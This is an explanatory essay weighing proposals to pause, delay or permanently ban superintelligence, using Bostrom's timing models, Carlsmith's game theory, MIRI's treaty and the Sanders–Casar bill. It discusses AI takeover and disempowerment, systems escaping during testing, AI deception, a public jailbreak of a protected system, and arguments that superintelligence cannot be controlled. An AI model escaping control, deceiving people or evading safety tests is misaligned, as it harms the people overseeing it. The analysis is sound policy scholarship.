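Supporters of an indefinite pause argue that nobody could undo the mistake if a superintelligence killed everyone or took permanent control, whereas governments that stopped development too early could let it resume. They conclude that the world should hold off until it knows more. Waiting is worthwhile only if people can end the pause and learn something during it, so what supporters say about ending it matters as much as what they say about the danger.

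### A mistake nobody could correct

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say advanced AI might cause disasters such as wars, mass unemployment, new biological weapons and police states. They think humanity could probably survive all of these. They worry more about superintelligence because it could permanently disempower people, and because the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

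They also doubt that developers will work out in time how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. A modern system's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, not written by engineers, and nobody can adjust those weights to give the system a chosen goal.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and say that even this would be unacceptable. Option value alone does not justify that conclusion. In the numerical example, a 10% chance of catastrophe makes building now worth 90, while waiting, learning the truth and then choosing is worth 93. Learning therefore adds at most 3, and a modest loss from delay would cancel that gain. Someone who wants to pause at 10% has to believe that extinction is much worse than the example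 assumes, or that nobody may impose such a risk however good the average outcome. Scher and colleagues lean towards the second view when they point out that society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. But their case does not depend much on the 10% figure, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

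Scher and colleagues argue against letting development continue until the danger is clearer. They say that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, and that waiting gradually removes the option to pause. Once a dangerous system exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is far more intrusive. Every year also adds AI chips that inspectors would have to find, and gives states more time to build secret facilities.

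### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a less demanding case in a 2026 essay. The essay is part of a series on solving the alignment problem, in which he says that safe development depends on progress in safety research, good evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back.

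The basic argument is that safety research takes time, and at each stage people need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. AI systems can do much of the research, but they need time too. By this reasoning, anyone who admits that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by slowing down, but still rejects slowing down, is in effect planning for everyone to die in those situations.

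Carlsmith finds the argument especially strong for "building the brakes", or creating the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Governments could learn to track AI chips and verify how others use them without yet stopping anyone. The benefit is almost entirely option value, and someone who wants to go ahead for now could support it.

In a note to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise states against merely preserving the option of a shutdown without starting one yet. They consider the situation already out of hand and are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

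Carlsmith considers how long an ideal pause should last, assuming that every developer complies, decision makers start and stop it rationally, and it has no side effects beyond delay. Even then, the pause is worth continuing only as long as the reduction in risk from superintelligence outweighs the added risk from ordinary deaths and other threats to civilisation. Carlsmith's rough figures support a pause of at least a few years, and perhaps a much longer one for someone who gives great weight to future generations. Carlsmith's main doubt is that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if AI tools made biological weapons easier to produce.

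Real governments may not cooperate, but Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how strongly incentives push countries to race. Suppose that two rival countries, A and B, could each build superintelligence. If A builds it, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise A shapes the world order. If B builds it, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise B shapes the world order. If both go slowly, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between what each would have chosen.

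A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position among the survivors may not be worth that. Carlsmith compares AI development to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, assuming that a rival will race can cause a race. The comparison fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever its rival does.

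### Standards at each stage

Carlsmith favours restraint modelled on a responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits to having certain safety measures in place before it develops more capable systems, rather than a single long stop after which the race resumes as before. Restraint would apply at every level of capability, with a standard for moving to the next level and a realistic way to meet it. The standard could also change. If secret projects were catching up, it might make sense to accept somewhat more risk in an authorised project.

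Such a scheme is still a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, but it lifts the prohibition one step at a time. If people learn more from small steps than from a complete halt, the steps would also raise the chance of learning the truth (λ in the formula for a pause that can fail), though one of them might turn out to be irreversible.

Somebody has to approve each step. Within one country, a company could submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its system is safe, to a regulator that keeps the company's secrets. This is much harder between rival countries. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to see the project's most sensitive methods, and the United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass them on. Carlsmith regards this as a serious obstacle. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on stopping than on how to start again,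 so a pause could last longer than any of them intended.

Secret research limits how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling AI chips could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophe for at least a few years, but that the difficulty of policing algorithmic research might cause a pause of several decades to fail.

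### How the proposals would end

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most writers have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end. The main proposals differ a good deal on this.

| Proposal | Duration | Conditions for lifting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, statement | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public support | Not specified |
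| If Anyone Builds It, draft treaty | Unlimited | None | All parties |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades | Suggested: a long record of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project | An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, by consensus |
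| Finke, recommendation | Five years, then a new phase | A new organisation proposes them during the first phase | The parties |

The press reported the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Others sound closer to supporting a permanent ban. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to reach for it. People who believe superintelligence is unnecessary have little reason to work towards meeting the statement's conditions.

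Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty is less permanent than its "unlimited duration" suggests. The phrase, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses, means only that the treaty has no expiry date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. A majority of a 15-member council could change technical limits, such as the amount of computing power allowed for training. Changing the treaty's purposes would take an amendment that no party opposed. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but this would not restore its freedom to build superintelligence, because it would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and other states could still use force to stop it.

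The draft treaty contains no plan for resuming development because its authors expect agreement on one to be an extra, difficult step. They say governments can agree that the race should stop while negotiating separately over what comes next. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the same website, they answer no, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would get round the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a monitoring regime "shouldn't last forever" even if it could, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

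These proposals are pauses because they are intended to let development resume, though they provide for this with varying success. The Statement sets conditions for resuming but gives no procedure for applying them. The draft treaty sets no such conditions, and although it has a procedure for changing the rules, a single government could block a change. The version in MIRI's summary would be easier to lift in this respect, because amendments would at first need only American and Chinese consent.

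Finke gives the parties five years to agree on conditions. If they failed, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. The deadline makes an accidental permanent ban less likely, but a government that wants to build could refuse every proposal and wait for the restrictions to lapse. AI developers who expected this could use the five years to prepare for a rapid expansion.

### How strict the condition should be

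People began arguing about the Statement's first condition as soon as it appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, collected the exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" issue and could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. He claimed that a simple call never to build superintelligence would have drawn no objection. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed and who thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

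The Statement does not use the word "proven". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He reads the condition as requiring a very low risk, though not zero, because never building one would also have serious downsides. But the wording allows stricter readings. The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on the builders' conduct as well as their methods. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two criteria.

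Carlsmith, who favours restraint, warns against being too strict about when a pause is justified and when it should end. Some advocates talk as if a pause would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk, however slowly safety research was advancing, and as if only a formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus should end it. Carlsmith argues that because other existential risks continue during a pause, the decision to lift it should depend on the benefits and drawbacks of a little more delay.

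The numerical example can show how much this matters. Suppose the pause never fails and the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%. Research halves it at regular intervals, and each year of delay forfeits 1% of whatever superintelligence would add to a future without it. If the authorities lift the pause after t years, when the chance of catastrophe is x, the pause is worth

30 + 0.99ᵗ × (70 − 100x)

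The term in brackets is the value of building at that point, 100 × (1 − x), minus the 30 that the world would have had anyway. The figures are illustrative, as before.

| Risk at which the pause ends | Value if the risk halves every 5 years | Value if the risk halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (build now) | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 83, after 12 years | 68, after 46 years |
| 5% | 85, after 17 years | 63, after 66 years |
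| 1% | 82, after 28 years | 52, after 113 years |
| 0.1% | 75, after 45 years | 42, after 179 years |
| 0% | 30, never lifted | 30, never lifted |

If research is fast, the best standard is a risk of about 5%, but a standard of 0.1% is still far better than building at once. If research is slow, the best standard is about 16%, and requiring 0.1% is worse than not pausing at all. In both cases, requiring zero risk gives the same 30 as a permanent ban, because repeatedly halving the risk never brings it to zero. Someone who thought each year of delay reduced the value of the outcome by much less than 1% would be right to choose a stricter standard, but still not zero.

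Supporters of a strict condition can reply that nobody will be able to measure the risk directly. Companies that stand to profit from the end of a pause will try to meet the wording of any test rather than its purpose. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had accepted the first result would have lifted its pause too soon. If tests tend to understate the risk in this way, it makes sense to demand a wide margin of safety.

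Finke adds that the best measures of the risk, such as progress in safety research, are harder to verify than a calendar date. A council of experts could estimate the risk directly, but governments might not accept its judgement. Bostrom similarly notes that rules allowing development once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

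Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered the charge of vagueness by telling Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a short public statement but a weaker defence of a treaty, because governments that have not agreed in advance on a condition for lifting the prohibition will have to agree on one later, when some may prefer to keep the prohibition whatever the evidence.

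Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and because leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still choose a shorter one. They also accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves, which is the kind of comparison Carlsmith asks for.

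Yudkowsky and Soares have a different answer to the worry that a strict condition could never be met. They expect today's scientists to fail because those scientists rely on trial and error, and there may be no second try with superintelligence. They propose using the pause to develop biotechnology that would make some future researchers far more intelligent. Those researchers might then be able to solve the problem on the first attempt, and so meet the condition.

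Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is for enhanced people to solve alignment during a pause. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since biologists would have to develop the technique and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at human speed. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves. Carlsmith would rather spend a pause on alignment research done largely by AI systems, which is faster but requires people to trust AI with the work before alignment is solved. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan avoids that risk, but it needs a pause to last for decades, and Carlsmith is confident of only a few years.

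## The case for going ahead

If superintelligence were paused while researchers worked on safety, people would go on dying of cancer, heart disease and old age. Bostrom builds the most developed case for going ahead on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He models when people alive today should want a launch if all that mattered was how long and how well they would live.

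### Surgery and Russian roulette

Several writers, including Stuart Russell, have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He prefers a comparison with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success would give the patient many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die of the disease first.

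Bostrom's first model offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

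(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the potential gain is so large. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader took the model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that it shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions. The model treats 1,400 years of life as worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people value their lives that way. Most would refuse, for example, a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

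### How long to wait

A patient who can postpone an operation has to decide for how long. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

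The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring.

To find the best t, compare what people gain and lose by waiting one more year when the risk has fallen to p. Research lowers the risk by about r × p. Meanwhile a share m₀ of the population dies, and with probability 1 − p those people miss a launch that would have succeeded. The survivors have one more year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁. Gain and loss balance when

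r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The best delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the model favours launching at once.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by 10% a year. Then r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. Launching at once would give people 700 more years of life on average, while waiting until then would give them about 910, even though a fifth of today's population would die before the launch.

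The next table applies the formulas to other rates of progress, again starting from a risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Average years of life remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% | 1,360 |

The best delay is shorter when progress in reducing the risk is very fast or very slow. Fast progress removes nearly all the risk within a short time, but if progress is slow, people die faster than the odds improve, so they do better to accept the risk while they are still alive. The best delay in this example is longest, at just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

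In the model, never launching is best only if research makes no progress and the risk is above 97%. Any steady progress eventually brings the risk down to p*, though it may take a long time. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at the end. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people who start at 99% should wait almost 16 years and then launch at the same 19%. A reader on LessWrong suspected that, because the model counts only people alive at the time, each year's population would find the same reason to postpone the launch again. The delays end in the model because the launch depends on the risk falling to a set level, and each year of research brings it closer to that level.

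### What people value

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions about what people want. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, then makes life after the launch twice as good, and finally lets each extra year count for less the more years a person already has. Bostrom's results for two starting points show how much this matters:

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 80%, falling 1% a year |
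|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

If safety research is reasonably fast, the best delay is around a decade or less. If it is slow and the danger is great, the best delay can range from 14 to 76 years, depending on how people value their own futures. Bostrom's general finding that delays should be modest therefore depends on safety research being fairly fast or the initial risk not being very high.

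A better future after superintelligence does not always justify launching it sooner. In Bostrom's model, assuming 10% yearly progress and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk of failure were below about 34%. Once the future is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters. People can miss it because they die while waiting or because the launch fails, and above 34% a failed launch is the more pressing danger.

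People's interests also conflict in ways the averages don't show. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no later chance, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favour a longer wait, since it gives more weight to the young. Bostrom thinks old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

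### Waiting until the system exists

In the timing model, safety research advances at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories about what may come. Afterwards they could test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. The easiest problems would go first, and progress would then slow. One of his scenarios starts when the capability arrives:

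| Period after the capability arrives | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the initial risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months and by much less over the next five years. If the risk is 50% when the capability arrives, the best plan is to pause for those 16 months and then launch. At 5%, the best pause is under four months, and at 80% it is a little over six years. Each pause ends exactly when research is about to slow down.

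Early delay adds less safety than late delay in this model, so it can be better to shorten the early part. Suppose that the capability is five years away, that the risk is 50% and that research meanwhile reduces it by only 5% a year. If decision makers could bring the capability forward to today, they should do so and then pause for 16 months. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 80% instead, the best plan is to use the full five years and then pause for another two. If the capability is 20 years away, hurrying is better even at a risk of 99%.

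Another model separates making the system safer from finding out how safe it is. When the capability arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 60% risk has a 60% chance of failing each test, so one result is weak evidence, but developers can use a series of results to tell terrible systems from the rest.

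Suppose the capability already exists. By the first test, about ten weeks in, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results, rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario from the table, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

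This is an argument from option value. Bostrom compares the best policy with testing to the best fixed pause without it. Traeger would call the difference quasi-option value. It is small, at most 3.6% of the total value in any scenario, and Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results allow an early launch. Most of the benefit of waiting in these models comes from making the system safer, a benefit the original numerical example left out.

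Bostrom and the supporters of an indefinite pause agree that waiting can be worthwhile, but disagree about when it is worth most. The formula for a pause that can fail shows why a short, late pause is appealing. Suppose such a pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent and the loss from delay is 0.5. If the chance of reckless building is still 5% and the chance of learning the truth is still 50%, the pause is worth 55.35, compared with 52.75 for the sturdy pause and 50 for building at once. It would beat building at once even if the chance of learning the truth were only 12%. These figures are illustrative, like the others in the example.

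### Whether anyone could stop in time

A late pause works only if somebody can stop at the critical moment. Bostrom thinks the simplest kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom says the leader is currently only a few months ahead, so its lead may not cover even the 16 months in his scenario. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Governments would have to prepare for this in advance, much as Carlsmith recommends.

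The models also assume that all the danger comes at launch. Until then, developers can safely own and study a system that might kill everyone if released. Someone who fears that such a system could escape during testing or be stolen should regard the months after the capability arrives as dangerous too. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because they think it is harder to control a dangerous system that already exists than to prevent one from being built. If they are right, the riskiest part of Bostrom's plan is developing the capability quickly.

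Bostrom has his own objections to stopping early, and lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including by becoming permanent. If governments paused too soon and nothing happened, people might be less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it could bring a sudden jump to much more capable systems. One reader replied that many items on the list describe pauses that fail, and that a successful one would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. That is true, but people deciding whether to pause cannot guarantee that the pause will succeed.

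These are reasons to doubt particular pauses, and Bostrom does not claim that they settle the matter.

### Large changes and the industrial revolution

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the AI researcher Barnett (2026) argues more directly for speed. He expects AI to bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products, and thinks these benefits largely justify accelerating it.

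Barnett has also attacked the argument from option value itself. In an online debate, an opponent argued that AI would probably change the world irreversibly, so people should take extra time to learn before training the most powerful systems. Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are just harder to reverse than small ones. The argument therefore seemed to him to be a general rule of delaying large changes to preserve options. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution for that reason. He thought that following the rule consistently in the past would have delayed a great deal of social, material and moral progress.

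His opponent answered that people in the eighteenth century could not have used the extra information. If they could have, a delay might have been right, and the good outcome does not show that caution would have been a mistake at the time.

Barnett's objection defeats the general rule, but economists who write about option value do not defend that rule. Traeger's condition for waiting depends on what a decision maker would learn and how much they might regret having acted, and the size of the change alone determines neither. A government that banned steam engines in 1760 would have learned little about factories, because it would have had none to observe. Industry also spread gradually, so countries could pass laws about working hours and smoke as problems appeared, and nobody had reason to think the first cotton mill might kill everyone. Superintelligence differs if a single launch could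 do so. But it may resemble steam in that people can learn about it only by working with systems close to it. If so, a long early pause would teach them little, and Barnett's example would support Bostrom's preference for pausing late.

### Objections to the models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says that the position Bostrom's paper supports is abhorrent. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. In his view, the paper gives readers striking reasons to hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one set of assumptions. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

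Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint on LessWrong. Bostrom replied there that he would not defend the paper's ethical stance as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He thinks it makes sense to study a complicated ethical question one piece at a time. He conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared. The critics have a point about how the paper reads, because it states many of its conclusions without the qualification, including the line that surgery is the right analogy.

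Häggström also objects that nobody has asked humanity, the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy, for its consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Kulveit thought the analogy had replaced the patient with a social planner. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it does not help a company that wants to cite them as a reason to go ahead, since the patient's consent is what makes risky surgery permissible.

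Critics also doubt that the models describe people's preferences accurately. Häggström expects that ordinary people, if asked, would not accept anywhere near a 20% risk of dying in 2030, or even a 1% risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not yet done.

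Even a weak concern for future generations would make a large difference. One reader reran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help those generations. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. In the earlier example with a 50% risk, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce life expectancy by about 11% and also bring the risk down to 6%. Waiting far longer than the optimum is therefore nearly as good for the people in the model. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers.

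An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), supports the same conclusion. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

The reader who reran the timing model also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the first model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrible, but the reader argued that it is better than a 97% chance of extinction because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people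 with very unequal lives. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a developer who launched a system knowing that it would probably kill everyone would be doing more than letting technology advance.

The surgery analogy also assumes that no other treatment is available. Several readers complained that Bostrom had modelled safety research in detail but had not estimated how likely medicine was to extend lives without superintelligence. He does show that if the death rate before launch fell to the rate he expects afterwards, the best pause in the scenario with a 50% risk would rise from 16 months to more than six years. Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would justify a longer wait. But he noted that longevity research had been slow so far and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen. He added that AI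 short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which would be another reason to pause late.

Finally, death is the worst outcome in any of Bostrom's models. A reader who posts as cousin_it thought that superintelligence could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which might be worse. Others questioned whether everyone would receive the extra years, since the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. Unequal access would reduce the average gain, but the reduction would have to be very large to matter much in a model that begins with 1,400 years. Servitude is harder to accommodate because, as in the numerical example, a catastrophe worse than extinction can justify even a pause that is quite likely to become permanent.

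## The case for a permanent ban

In Bostrom's timing model, never launching is the best choice only if catastrophe is almost certain and research does nothing to reduce the risk. Some people think both conditions hold. Others support a permanent ban because they think life without superintelligence is good enough, or because they do not trust future governments to lift a ban only when it is safe. This distrust is also an objection to option value itself, because it implies that the freedom to choose later is a danger.

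### Who wants a permanent ban

Few writers defend a permanent ban, and many who call for a "ban" want only a pause. H.F. defended a future without superintelligence on the Effective Altruism Forum and complained that even Yudkowsky would not rule out building it one day.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the non-profit ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. The stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to "achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, which could describe a permanent ban. But ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed a 20-year pause on superintelligence while governments built the institutions to develop advanced AI safely. RUSI, a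 British defence think tank, has published a call for a prohibition, first in Britain and then worldwide. The reason given is that no state has an interest in "a technology that no one can control", which would no longer apply if someone learned to control superintelligence.

The American protest group Stop AI explicitly calls for a permanent ban, and the bill from Sanders and Casar also calls for one in its terms.

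### The Sanders–Casar bill

The text that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 sets a somewhat higher threshold for superintelligence than their earlier summary did. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, while the summary also covered systems that only matched it.

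The summary from Sanders and Casar gives the ban no expiry date and no condition for lifting it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban is still permanent in the introduced bill. The pause on other advanced AI would last only until a new regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had its rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Stan, the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations.

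Sanders had included a clause for lifting the moratorium in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* explains that this law would have to end the moratorium expressly. The sponsors describe no such clause for the September bill's ban on superintelligence, so it counts as a permanent ban, though a later Congress could repeal it.

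The reasons supporters give for the bill are more conditional than its terms. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar those "too powerful to control". Neither says what should happen if control became possible. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill, told Cappelletti that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". In November, Casar proposed a shorter bill that would pause AI that designs and builds better AI "until we have better control on the situation", in remarks linked from Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

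The September bill would also restrict what people could learn while it was in force. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that showed even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason magazine objects that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. The bill would also stop safety researchers from studying deception in any system capable of it, unless the new department allowed such work. Losing that knowledge would matter little to someone who never intends to lift the ban, but it would remove much of the reason for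 a pause.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never be able to control a superintelligence, however long they study the problem. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for orders, and may take the passenger to the gym for the sake of their health.

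As a self-driving car relies more on its own judgement, it makes fewer foolish mistakes, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that no form of control, or mixture of forms, keeps people both safe and in charge. Explicit control even leads to a paradox, because a machine ordered to "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no checking program could decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The argument takes any program and adds an instruction to do harm once that program finishes. A checker that could tell whether the combined program was harmful could also tell whether the original would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

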